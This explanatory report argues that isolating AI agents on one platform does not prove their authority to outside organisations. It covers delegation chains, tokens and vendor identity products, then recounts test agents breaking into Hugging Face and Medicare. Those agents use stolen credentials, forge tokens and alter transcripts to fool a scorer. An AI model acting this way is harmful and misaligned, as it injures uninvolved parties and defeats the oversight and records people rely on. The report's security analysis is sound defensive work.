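# Why isolating AI agents on one platform does not prove their authority on another

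## What isolation controls and what another organisation needs to know

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as calling other programs or placing orders, for a person or organisation called its principal. Most agents run on a platform, such as an AI laboratory's product or a cloud provider's hosting service, which starts the agent, gives it tools and controls its environment. Platform operators commonly isolate, or sandbox, their agents by limiting which files they can read, which network addresses they can contact and which tools they can call, and by logging what they do.

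Isolation addresses the operator's concern about how much harm an agent could do from where it runs. When the agent sends a request to another company, that company has to decide whether to honour it. This report calls that company the receiving organisation; technical texts call it the relying party. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have argued that receiving organisations lack the information they need about agents, and that controls on the agent itself will not supply it.

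### An order that passes through three companies

In this invented example, a manufacturer called Acme has an agent that runs on a cloud platform. On Monday Acme tells the agent that it may spend up to $5,000 on parts from supplier B, delivery included, until Friday. B's own agent takes the order and hands the delivery to an agent of carrier C, which may charge no more than $400. Everybody is honest, and Acme agreed to the hand-off.

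Acme gave its agent authority, meaning permission to do a given thing for a given principal within stated limits. The successive grants, from Acme to its agent and then to B's and C's agents, form a delegation chain. In a sound chain, no agent may pass on more authority than it received, so C's $400 must fit within the $5,000.

On Tuesday, B receives a request for $3,200 of bearings for Acme, along with a credential. A credential is data that the sender presents to prove an identity or a permission. The simplest kind is a bearer token, a string of characters that works for whoever holds it. If Acme's agent pastes its token into the wrong web form, whoever finds it can order as Acme, and B cannot tell the difference.

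A digital signature helps B verify a message. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, defines it as a cryptographic mark that only a key's holder can make but anybody can check. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which B can use to confirm that the mark was made with the private key and that the message has not changed since.

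Signatures also allow proof of possession, a check that whoever presents a credential holds the secret key that belongs to it. The issuer writes the agent's public key into the credential, and the agent signs fresh details with each request, such as the time and the address it is contacting. A thief who copies the credential alone cannot produce that signature. The OpenID Foundation maintains a widely used login standard, and its security profile for bank transfers and similar requests already requires tokens tied to their sender, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper written for the foundation.

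Still, a valid signature shows B only that some key made it. B must also know whose key it is, which is easy within a trust domain. A trust domain is the set of systems that accept identities issued by the same authority, such as everything behind one company's staff login. Acme's agent may have a strong identity in its platform's trust domain, but B is outside that domain and can't identify the key's owner as easily.

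### The argument

1. Isolation limits what an agent can reach from the environment in which it runs.
2. The log of that environment is the operator's own record.
3. A receiving organisation sees neither the environment nor the log. It sees a request and a credential.
4. The request and the credential prove an agent's authority only if they carry evidence of it that an outsider can check, and isolating the agent puts no such evidence there.
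5. Therefore isolation alone gives the receiving organisation neither proof of authority nor attribution, which means establishing afterwards which agent acted, who ran it and who authorised it.

What an agent can reach differs from what it is authorised to do, even in a very tight sandbox. Suppose the platform lets Acme's agent contact B's ordering system and nothing else. That setting allows both a $50 order and a $50,000 order. If the operator added a spending cap and a Friday cut-off, it would be enforcing Acme's instructions exactly, but B would still not know what they were. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) note in *Position*, a conference paper on why agents need what they call authenticated delegation, that a company running an agent can monitor it and block particular actions or parts of a website, but does not communicate those limits to the service at the other end. In their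 hypothetical case, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal's software treats it as a physician and opens every record, including a video. The agent can process only text, so its diagnosis ignores the video, and nothing prompts the portal to ask for a human check.

One organisation's logs are not enough to prove an agent's authority to another. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) notes that one party may control the operational records, somebody may have altered them, or they may be unavailable when a reviewer needs them. Signing a record commits the operator to that account of events but, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes, does not prove that the action happened. Even an unaltered log can mislead. South reports that when an agent calls another service on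 a user's behalf, the log entry often looks exactly as if the user had made the call.

An organisation can learn little about an AI agent from its request alone. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that an attacker can copy an AI system's name into a message, and that the access tokens services issue to programs usually identify only a user or a device at one service. A stronger internal identity is also hard to use outside the organisation that issued it. South's OpenID paper explains why, using the example of SPIFFE, a standard for giving each running program a short-lived cryptographic identity document. The issuer can vouch for the program because it knows and controls the infrastructure the program runs on. Two companies that share no infrastructure can't rely on this, so an agent needs an identity that a third party can verify without inspecting the host.

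According to that paper, existing methods in October 2025 worked well for an agent using several tools inside one trust domain with a user present, but had large gaps once agents crossed between domains, worked unattended for days or delegated to one another. South's example is a financial adviser's agent that must collect data from a client's bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single login provider can vouch for the client at all three.

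### Six questions for a receiving organisation

For B, "proof of authority" involves six separate questions, and an arrangement that settles one may not settle the next.

1. **Who runs the agent?** B needs the name of an operator who can stop it, here the company behind Acme's cloud platform.
2. **For whom does it act?** The message names Acme. B wants to know that Acme stands behind it.
3. **What permission did it receive, and may it pass that permission on?** B needs the $5,000 limit and the Friday deadline. C needs to know that Acme allowed the delivery job to go to somebody else.
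4. **Does this exact request fall within the permission?** Bearings from B at $3,200 do. Office chairs do not.
5. **Is the permission still in force?** Acme may have cancelled it on Tuesday morning.
6. **Could a third party establish all this later without taking the platform's word?** An auditor or a court might have to, if Acme refuses to pay.

A credential can be valid without showing who runs the agent. The Model Context Protocol, a popular standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, relied on a scheme that let any program register itself and receive credentials. According to South, this produced many anonymous clients with no link to a developer or an accountable organisation. Agents that work through a web browser raise a similar problem, because they act through the user's own screens and a website can hardly tell the agent from the user.

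Checking each request against a permission separately can miss a violation. Two orders of $3,000 are each within Acme's limit but together exceed it. B can catch this by adding up its own sales, but if Acme had allowed two suppliers, neither could have checked the total alone.

South calls revocation, the withdrawal of a grant before it expires, largely unsolved for delegation chains. Some token formats let a holder quickly make a narrower copy for the next agent without contacting the original issuer, but this leaves no clear mechanism for passing a cancellation down the chain. If Acme cancels on Wednesday, C's agent may still present a valid-looking $400 grant on Thursday. One remedy in the paper is to cap the number of operations a credential allows, which limits the damage if a cancellation arrives late.

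Chan and colleagues propose an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one running session with its own user and history, and list four conditions for trusting it. The ID must be unaltered, the named author must have created it, it must belong to the instance presenting it, and the recipient must trust the author. Attaching Acme's genuine ID to another agent, which they call instance spoofing, violates the third condition. Existing cryptography can help with the first three conditions but not with trust in the author. The paper leaves that trust, and the accuracy of the ID's contents, out of its scope. B needs both, because an unfamiliar platform can sign a false statement.

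### How the researchers reason

None of these papers is mainly about sandboxes. Chan's group starts from what happens when an agent malfunctions. An aircraft has a tail number that leads to its maintenance history, and a consumer product has a serial number for recalls, but an agent has nothing comparable that would let a stranger find whoever can shut it down. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) broadens this by distinguishing changes to an agent's own behaviour, which are like driver training, from shared systems built outside the agent, which are like traffic lights. One such shared system is identity binding, which authenticates a person or company and links that identity to an agent or its actions, as registration links a car to a driver. The identity need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when a dispute requires.

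They also explain why the tokens in common use fall short. OAuth is the standard that lets a user give one application access to their account at another, as when a scheduling app reads a calendar. An OAuth token is specific to one service, so it cannot link an agent's activity across different counterparties or tie a sub-agent to the agent that created it. On Thursday, B and C may each hold a token that is valid for its own purposes, with nothing to connect both tokens to a single purchase.

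South and colleagues start earlier, at the moment of the request. They argue that a third party must be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has granted the permissions the action needs. Their proposal extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login layer built on OAuth. The user logs in with a provider, registers the agent there and issues a delegation token that states what the agent may do. A service that receives the agent's request can then check both the user's identity and the delegation with that provider. B would depend on the provider instead of on what Acme's platform reports about its own sandbox.

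*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) states that "Local control and cross-domain reliance are different requirements", because a receiving organisation needs grounds for its decision that the other side cannot both define and satisfy alone. Beyer (2026), in *Problem Statement for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, adds that applications tend to encode delegation in their own logic or tokens, in forms other platforms cannot interpret. Beyer's text is an individual's draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards and has not endorsed it.

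### Where the argument is open to challenge

A platform could vouch for its agents. South and colleagues support this, objecting only to weak methods such as writing the user's name into a request as plain text. They suggest that AI companies act as login providers or issue verifiable credentials. The evidence of authority would then come from the platform's signed statement, so isolation *alone* would still not prove it. If B already has a contract with the platform's operator, a signed statement may be enough for $3,200 of bearings, though an auditor would still be relying on the operator's word.

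Commercial law raises a more serious objection. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be liable for what a third party reasonably believed the agent could do, even if the principal never explicitly authorised it. The rule exists so that sellers do not have to investigate every buyer's credentials. South and colleagues discuss a 2024 tribunal decision in British Columbia that held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. They think it is uncertain how the law will treat more autonomous agents. The case also seems a poor guide for B, because nobody doubted that the chatbot was Air Canada's. B has only a message that names Acme, and Acme may deny that the agent was its own.

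Investigators can also trace an agent to the person responsible without agent IDs. Chan and colleagues imagine a scammer whose agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies to make fraudulent calls. IDs linking each sub-agent to its parent would lead investigators back to the scammer, perhaps after a warrant for the companies' logs. But the authorities could also trace internet addresses through service providers, and Chan and colleagues cautiously estimate that IDs would save time but might not enable anything otherwise impossible. That seems right for the police, but a parts supplier with an unpaid invoice has no warrant to obtain those records.

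IDs also have drawbacks. They could expose users to tracking, and the same paper recommends only limited experiments in settings such as large financial transactions, with services still open to agents that have no ID. South and colleagues list further worries about their own scheme: friction, more power for big login providers, and errors in turning plain-language instructions into exact permissions. Proof of authority also does not replace isolation. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that hostile text in a web page or document can redirect an agent after it has passed an authorisation check. A sandbox may then be the only thing that limits the damage.

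Much of the recent writing on this problem comes from companies that sell identity software, and their commercial interest is more likely to affect the remedies they propose than their diagnosis. WorkOS, one such company, paid for some of the time spent on the OpenID Foundation paper, and the acknowledgements in *Position* list Microsoft among the funders of Samuele Marro, one of its authors. The premises do not depend on these interests, and Chan's group, led from a governance research centre, reached a similar diagnosis earlier and made a more reserved recommendation. South names Microsoft and Okta among the firms that already offer identity products for agents, and reports that those products so far work together only to a limited extent.

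## Agent identities issued by one platform

The AI laboratories Anthropic and OpenAI and the cloud providers Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) sell the kind of confinement and logging that the argument is about. The laboratories focus on running an agent and keeping credentials out of its reach. The cloud providers also offer a directory where each agent has its own entry, much as each employee does.

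### How the laboratories run agents

Claude Tag, a product in public beta, puts Anthropic's Claude model into the workplace chat service Slack. A user mentions Claude in a channel and asks, for example, for a chart of last week's signups. As Anthropic describes the process, Claude works in a sandbox that serves only that conversation thread and holds no stored credentials. Requests for outside data leave through a gateway called Agent Proxy, which checks the destination against lists of permitted addresses, takes the matching credential from a separate store and attaches it to the request. Claude never sees the credential, so a hostile web page can't trick it into giving the credential away, although the page might still trick it into misusing the access.

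An administrator at the customer's company sets up Claude's accounts. Claude posts in Slack as the Claude app, and its proposed changes on the code-hosting site GitHub carry the name of the Claude GitHub App. Elsewhere it uses a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Each private channel has its own Claude identity, while a workspace's public channels share one, according to Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag*. Anthropic records the network calls Claude makes with these credentials, and each connected service keeps its own log of Claude's actions. If Claude had an account at B, B would therefore have a log too, but it would not show who had asked Claude to act.

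Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes how developers who build their own agents with Claude Managed Agents register their users' credentials for outside services in a vault, then refer to the vault by its ID when they start a session. OpenAI's Agents API has a similar vault. In one OpenAI example, a developer stores a GitHub access token with the address of the one server that should receive it. GitHub receives a token it issued itself and treats the agent as the token's owner. OpenAI's API also keeps the inputs and outputs of each session, but those records belong to the developer's side of the exchange.

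B can learn little from the platform's name about how tightly it confines an agent, because customers choose the settings and B can't see which ones Acme chose. OpenAI allows outbound connections from its hosted sandbox by default, and a developer can turn them off or list up to 100 permitted hosts. The security firm Pluto Security found that Claude Managed Agents also start with unrestricted internet access, though the network limits held up in its tests. A new Claude Tag environment starts with access to a narrower set of software-download and developer sites.

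### Agents with an entry in a company directory

Microsoft Entra manages staff logins for companies and gives each customer a separate directory, called a tenant. Entra Agent ID, which Microsoft has released for general use, adds AI agents to that directory. According to Microsoft, an agent identity has no password or key of its own. Administrators create it from a template called a blueprint, which holds the keys and requests tokens for every agent created from it. An Acme administrator could therefore stop all of Acme's purchasing agents by disabling one blueprint. An agent's entry can also name a sponsor, the person or group responsible for it. The entry is similar to the tail number that Chan's group wanted agents to have, but B can't look it up because it is in Acme's directory.

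Only services that accept tokens from Acme's tenant can use the identity. Entra logs the agent's sign-ins and any changes to its entry, and Acme's administrators read those logs. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about how easily they can pick out the agents. Microsoft describes an audit log label that marks each agent, but it also states in an FAQ that audit logs don't separate agents from other identities by default, and suggests looking up each ID.

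The AWS equivalent, AgentCore Identity, is part of Bedrock, the company's platform for AI models and agents. AgentCore creates an identity automatically when a customer deploys an agent on its hosting service, and customers can create identities manually for agents that run elsewhere. AWS's *Understanding workload identities* describes these as the digital identity of agents "within the AWS environment". Agents use them mainly to access a vault of stored credentials. According to AWS's *AgentCore Identity terminology*, the vault releases a credential only to the combination of agent and user that first obtained it. If Dana, Acme's purchasing manager, connects her account at B through one agent, a colleague can't use that agent to order as Dana.

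It is less clear how much of this identity an outside company would see. AWS's terminology page defines an "agent access token" as an AWS-signed token with information about both the agent and the user, which downstream services can use in their decisions. AWS's programming reference, *get_workload_access_token*, calls the token that represents both identities "opaque", which usually means that recipients shouldn't try to read it. These may be different tokens. AWS's *Features of AgentCore Identity* also describes an "impersonation flow", in which the agent uses credentials that someone has given it and the receiving service bases its decision on those credentials. In that flow, B would see Dana's login but not AgentCore's pairing of agent and user.

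SPIFFE, the identity standard for running programs, has a similar limit. *AWS Web Identity Token*, from the identity company SPIRL, shows how to build a SPIFFE ID from an AWS account number and a label such as "production". Acme's own services can interpret that account number and label, but B cannot.

### Acme's agent inside Acme's systems

Suppose Acme's agent runs on Bedrock and Acme's staff log in through Entra. Entra Agent ID accepts agents from Bedrock and the automation tool n8n, according to *Service Dependencies* (2026), a page that tracks changes in Microsoft's documentation. Before ordering bearings, Dana asks the agent to check the parts budget in Acme's finance system. The agent presents an Entra token, which is a signed list of fields called claims.

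Microsoft lists the claims for an agent that acts on behalf of a user. Separate claims identify Acme's tenant, Dana and the agent. Another lists the permissions that the agent may use for her, and the code 11 marks the caller as an AI agent. The finance system can therefore answer the first two of the six questions immediately. It can use the agent's ID to find its entry in Acme's directory, with its blueprint and perhaps its sponsor, and it can see that the agent acts for Dana.

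The permission and the exact request are harder, but Acme controls both ends and can fill the gaps. A permission such as "create orders" contains no dollar limit, so Acme has to write the $5,000 rule into the finance system or the agent's tools. OpenAI sells a version of the second approach for agents that companies build in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* explains that a builder can, for example, restrict an email tool to recipients at one domain. Such a rule limits what the agent can ask a service to do but does not filter what the service sends back.

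If Dana changes her mind on Tuesday, an administrator can disable the agent. Entra will then issue it no more tokens, but those already issued may still work. In Microsoft's sample, the token expires about eight hours after issue, so a finance system that checked only the signature and expiry time could keep accepting it until then. Acme can add a live check because it owns the system.

Later, Acme's auditors can match the finance system's log with Entra's sign-in log and AWS's records. An outside auditor could do this only with Acme's cooperation, and would have to rely on records kept by Acme and its suppliers. With some extra work by its programmers, Acme can use the platform to answer five of the questions, but the sixth only partly.

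### What supplier B receives

The Entra token doesn't help the agent buy bearings. Microsoft issues tokens for an agent identity only in the tenant where the identity was created, and the agent can't use them to access another tenant's systems. Even if B also runs on Entra, it has nothing from Acme's agent to check.

With AWS's outbound identity federation, a program running on AWS requests a signed token addressed to an outside service and sends it there. According to AWS, the outside service reads the issuer's web address from the token, confirms that it already trusts that issuer, downloads the matching public keys, verifies the signature and then checks the remaining claims. OpenAI publishes a decoded example, and the table below shows Acme's order in the same fields.

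| Claim | What B reads | What B can check | What B still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | A web address for one AWS customer account | AWS signed the token for that account | Whether the account is Acme's, unless Acme gave B the address beforehand |
| Audience (`aud`) | The address of B's ordering system | The sender requested the token for use at B | Which order it was for |
| Subject (`sub`) | The name of a role in that account, such as "Purchasing" | A program with that role requested the token | Which agent used the role, and for whom |
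| Issue and expiry times (`iat`, `exp`) | Two times, five minutes apart | The token is fresh | Whether Acme's permission lasts until Friday or ended this morning |
| Token ID (`jti`) | A serial number | Whether B has seen this token before | What Acme's own records show about it |
| Account and organisation numbers | AWS's customer numbers | AWS vouches for them | The company's legal name |
| Role labels | For example, "environment: production" | The role had this label | What the label means at Acme |
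| Request labels | For example, "workload: batch-ingest" | The program supplied this label | Whether anybody at Acme approved it |

The order for $3,200 of bearings is sent with the token, but the token contains nothing about the order. The sample also has no proof of possession, so a thief who copied the token could send B a different order during those five minutes, unless B refuses to accept the same token ID twice.

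B can still keep the token as evidence, signed by AWS, that a program in a particular account contacted it. If Acme had registered that account with B, Acme would struggle to claim that a stranger placed the order, although it could claim that its agent exceeded its instructions. To settle that dispute, somebody would need to see the instructions, which are on Acme's side. The token requests, which AWS says it logs in its CloudTrail activity log, are also on Acme's side.

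Acme could try to put the spending limit in the token. An administrator might label the purchasing role "max-order: 5000", and AWS would sign that label with the rest of the token. This would work between two companies that had agreed on what the label means, and it is probably the easiest improvement for Acme and B to make. They would have to settle whether the figure is in dollars, whether it applies to each order or to the week's total, and whether it includes delivery. They would also have to attach the label to the role, not to the token request. A program supplies request labels itself, so an agent manipulated by a hostile web page might write in a higher figure unless Acme's settings prevented it.

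### A borrowed login or an account of its own

Acme could also avoid federation and use an ordinary account at B. The agent then either borrows Dana's login or has its own.

Anthropic has used both methods. In the earlier version of Claude in Slack, each user linked a personal Claude account, according to Anthropic. Claude Tag still works that way in one-to-one messages, where it uses that person's connections and most results appear under their name. In shared channels it uses its own accounts. Anthropic says this is because agents now respond to events long after the person who assigned the task has logged off, and because no single person's permissions are the right ones when three engineers and a product manager are all giving Claude instructions.

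For B, a borrowed login is the worse arrangement. The program can do everything Dana may do, and B can't tell which of them placed an order. If B notices something odd and blocks the account, it locks Dana out as well. A borrowed login can also put the wrong person's name on an order. OpenAI lets the builder of a ChatGPT agent choose between each user's own account and a shared "agent-owned" connection, and it requires the shared kind in Slack. It warns builders against setting up the shared connection with a personal account, because colleagues could then act through that account. If Dana used her account at B this way, a colleague's order would arrive in her name.

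If the agent has its own account, B can see that it is an agent. B can cap the account at $5,000, and the cap would hold even if Acme's controls failed. Anthropic also points out that revoking Claude's identity ends its access everywhere that identity was in use, which is easier than checking dozens of personal accounts.

The drawback is that B can't tell which person made a request. Everyone in a Claude Tag channel gets the same access, so an employee who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings allow that. *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack*, by the security company Tenable, compares this to the automated accounts that companies already use to release software. Anthropic plans to add an option that makes Claude act only if the requesting user also has permission. Claude's code proposals on GitHub link back to the Slack thread they came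 from, which helps Acme find whoever asked, but B would need access to Acme's Slack to follow the link.

When an agent acts on behalf of a user, Microsoft's token identifies both Dana and the agent, rather than only one of them. This design is better and would help B, but Entra provides it only within Acme's tenant. For systems that require a user account, Microsoft can also give an agent its own, with a code in the token that marks it as an agent's account.

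### How far federation answers the argument

The strongest reply to the argument is that platforms can federate, meaning that one accepts identities that another issued. OpenAI accepts the AWS tokens described above. An administrator enters the AWS issuer's address in OpenAI's settings, links the exact AWS role to an OpenAI service account and can narrow what that account may do. OpenAI then exchanges each incoming token for one of its own, so nobody has to store a long-lived key that a thief could copy. A company can also import an AgentCore agent into the registry of the login provider Okta. According to Okta, the agent can't act on anything until a developer has configured it to exchange tokens for a signed-in user.

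In these examples, though, one customer usually controls both systems. The company that owns the AWS role also owns the OpenAI project, and Acme's administrators would import Acme's agent into Acme's Okta registry. The customer already knows whose agent it is and what it is for, and federation saves it from copying keys between the systems. B, by contrast, has to decide whether to trust somebody else's agent.

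Microsoft comes closest to that case with blueprints that a software maker can publish for other companies. According to Microsoft, a customer can add a blueprint to its own tenant and use it to create agent identities there. If Acme published one and B added it, B would have a record of who built the agent and an identity that it could restrict or switch off. But B's administrator would choose the permissions, so they would reflect Acme's $5,000 limit only if somebody told B about it. Microsoft also advises services not to grant access based on the blueprint's ID, because many agents may share it.

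Federation between two companies therefore still needs work in advance. B has to get each customer's issuer address from that customer, and AWS's sample code for receiving services starts with a hand-made list of these addresses. Each AWS account has its own address, so a supplier with two hundred customers on AWS would need at least two hundred entries. B then has to decide what each identity may do, and agree with Acme on how to express limits. Acme can cut the agent off quickly by disabling its role, since tokens last only five minutes in the sample. If the same role also buys office supplies, Acme has to send B a separate message to stop only the bearing purchases.

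This work is manageable for an established customer, and a registered issuer plus a capped account is probably enough for a $3,200 sale of bearings. Those measures help carrier C much less. B's agent passes on the delivery job, but the token from Acme's agent names B as its audience, and C should reject a token addressed to another company. The token has probably also expired by the time C's agent starts work. C has only B's word that Acme allowed the hand-off and agreed to pay up to $400.

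## When OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face and Medicare

In the Acme example, everybody wants supplier B to know whose agent it is dealing with. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had authorised them to go there, and they used other people's login credentials. Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail within days, but it named no operator until OpenAI contacted it on July 20, a week after the attack ended.

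### What Hugging Face could see

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had intended them to work without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13, ran code on 41 of the machines that process its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

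Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous agent system that carried out thousands of actions from many short-lived sandboxes. The company's analysts used an AI model on a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline and list the credentials the intruder had touched. They could not tell which model had powered the attack, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or one that anybody could download. The disclosure names no operator and says the company had reported the matter to law enforcement. As of July 20, the company had still not publicly attributed the attack, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

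More logging on Hugging Face's side would probably not have helped much. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later timeline from Hugging Face that covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The company rebuilt them from logs that the agents had left on a code sandbox they were using, so it already had a detailed record from the intruder's side. But those logs recorded commands, and a command looks the same whoever runs the agent that issues it.

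OpenAI says that on July 10 one of its agents found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset, checked that the accounts could upload files, and shared the tokens with other agents. Anything an agent uploaded with one of those tokens would have appeared under that user's name. This is the same problem as Dana's borrowed login, but worse, because these users had not lent their accounts to anyone. The agents also sent some requests through other companies' services, including an application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had put online, which added more uninvolved parties to the trail.

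### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI did not know either. On July 17 it asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but did not yet connect it with Hugging Face.

The connection came from an account on another company's file-storage service, which OpenAI's report calls "Organization 1". The agents had been storing stolen data and tools in the account, which belonged to one of the service's users. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files it preserved from the account, and on July 20 it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. It had also found the same storage account and the hostname of an OpenAI server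 in its own investigation. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who summarized a talk OpenAI gave in August in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was how OpenAI found out it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced the link on July 21.

The match is strong evidence because two unrelated intruders are unlikely to share the same stolen credentials, the same borrowed storage account and an OpenAI hostname. Leaked credentials alone would be weak evidence, since anybody can pick them up. Making the match required information from both companies. Hugging Face had a clue that it may not have been able to interpret, and OpenAI had the stolen credentials but didn't know what its agents had done with them. Proposals for linking audit records across organisations would make such comparisons routine, so they would no longer depend on luck.

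In practice, attribution depended on the operator, though I would not claim that it had to. Hugging Face already had the hostname, and the police might eventually have traced it, much as Chan and colleagues expect them to trace a scammer through internet addresses. But an operator with something to hide could have cancelled the test, deleted its files and said nothing, and Hugging Face would then have had to wait for the slower police trace.

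OpenAI's own logs were not enough. It received an alert about these tests on June 27, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop them. A second alert on July 5 led to repairs, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how much the agents were communicating with one another. It also says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. For much of that time, OpenAI had records that could have identified the agents, but it was not looking for an intruder.

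### Who can check OpenAI's account

OpenAI's admission that the agents were its own is easy to believe because it went against the company's interests. Its account of what the agents were told to do, and why they went to Hugging Face, needs more checking, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

OpenAI let outsiders look at some of it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

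The outside investigators relied on logs that OpenAI supplied. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of an improvised message board where agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI provided it several times. OpenAI also set the dates they covered and could remove non-public information from their report, although they say that no unexplained removal mattered to their conclusions. Their task did not include confirming the claims in OpenAI's own report.

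They tested the data where they could, drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the run that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant traffic. This is a good check on whether the transcripts match the board, but weaker evidence that OpenAI had handed over everything, because both sets of data came from OpenAI.

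The agents had also interfered with the records. To fool the program that scored their test, some worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were small, obvious trials, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. The copy of the message board dates from July 20, by which time agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran it. Because the transcripts were too long for people to read, the three researchers left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

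Hugging Face's log is useful because OpenAI did not produce it. Hugging Face says it cut off the intruders' access on July 13, and the transcripts match. The accounts differ on motive. In the timeline that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face concludes that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI takes much the same view in its report. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. I find Wijk and colleagues' reading more persuasive, but Hugging Face cannot settle the question from the commands alone.

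The table sets the six questions against what Hugging Face could establish by itself.

| Question | On Hugging Face's evidence alone | What supplied the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the agent? | No operator it could name | The match with OpenAI's files on July 20 |
| For whom does it act? | The tokens named users who had no part in it | OpenAI's statement that the agents were taking its own test |
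| What permission did it receive? | Unknown | Test instructions in OpenAI's transcripts, which allowed only one specified method of attack |
| Does the request fall within it? | No: Hugging Face had not let anybody into its production systems | Nothing further needed |
| Is the permission still in force? | The leaked tokens still worked when the agents found them | Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials |
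| Could a third party establish this later? | Partly, from its log of the attack | An outside review, on data from OpenAI |

Hugging Face could answer the fourth question by itself because an intruder breaks the service's own rules. B cannot see the rule that matters in its case, which is Acme's $5,000 limit.

### Medicare and the other test breaches

In a second incident, OpenAI's agents accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government in September. The incident came up in parliamentary testimony in October.

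Hugging Face waited about a week to learn whose agents had attacked it. Australian officials waited about three months if they had no other way to trace the access, and OpenAI already knew during the last part of that delay. An operator that identifies its agents first also decides, within legal limits, when anyone else finds out. But the dates alone don't show what the portal's own logs recorded, so the Australian case adds less to the argument than the Hugging Face case does.

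Models from Anthropic and Google have also entered outside organisations during tests. Those breaches matter to this argument only for who found out first. A case resembles Hugging Face's if the organisation first heard from the laboratory, but it would be a counterexample if the organisation had identified the laboratory from its own logs.

### Agents that will not identify themselves

These incidents seem to support schemes for portable proof of authority, meaning evidence that an agent carries with it and an outsider can check. They also suggest the most serious objection to such schemes, which is that an agent acting outside its permission has no valid proof to show and no need to show any. OpenAI's agents were using whatever logins they could find in places they should not have been, and they would have ignored a better identity standard too.

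One reply is to make the service responsible for checking authority, so that Hugging Face would refuse any request without valid proof. How well this would have worked varies between steps of the attack.

Proof of possession would have helped most with the 14 leaked bearer tokens, which would have been useless to the agents if Hugging Face had required it. People who leave tokens in public files might leave their secret keys there too, but a key can stay inside a device that never reveals it, while a bearer token has to be sent with every request. The drawback is that ordinary users' short scripts would all have to sign their requests.

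The Modal customer's application is a similar case. OpenAI says it required no authentication, while Willison's timeline mentions a weak access key. Either way, strangers could easily use the application, and the agents made it a base for attacking somebody else. A stricter check might have slowed the agents, although they were good at finding other routes.

A refusal rule also has to distinguish agents from people. Hugging Face exists to share files, and much of its traffic comes from people and simple programs that have no delegation to show. If only agents have to prove their authority, a rogue agent will pose as a person, which is easy through a web browser. If everyone has to prove something, the service is no longer open. B can more reasonably turn strangers away because it sells to registered companies. A shop can also block agents, as Amazon did with Meta's shopping agent, but only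 those it recognises.

Portable authority would have helped least once the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. A malicious dataset made Hugging Face's own machines run the agents' commands, and requests from those machines carried Hugging Face's own credentials. According to OpenAI, on July 12 an agent used signing material from Hugging Face's production systems to forge a token, then used the token to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. The token would have passed a signature check because the key was genuine. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes most of the attack's progress after the first break-in to exposed service credentials. It recommends narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and closer monitoring of the accounts that programs use. These measures are sensible, but they are mostly another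 form of containment, applied by the receiving platform.

### Proof that does not rely on the agent

The objection applies only if the agent decides whether to identify itself. A platform could instead sign every outgoing request in its own name at a gateway like Anthropic's Agent Proxy, whatever the agent intended.

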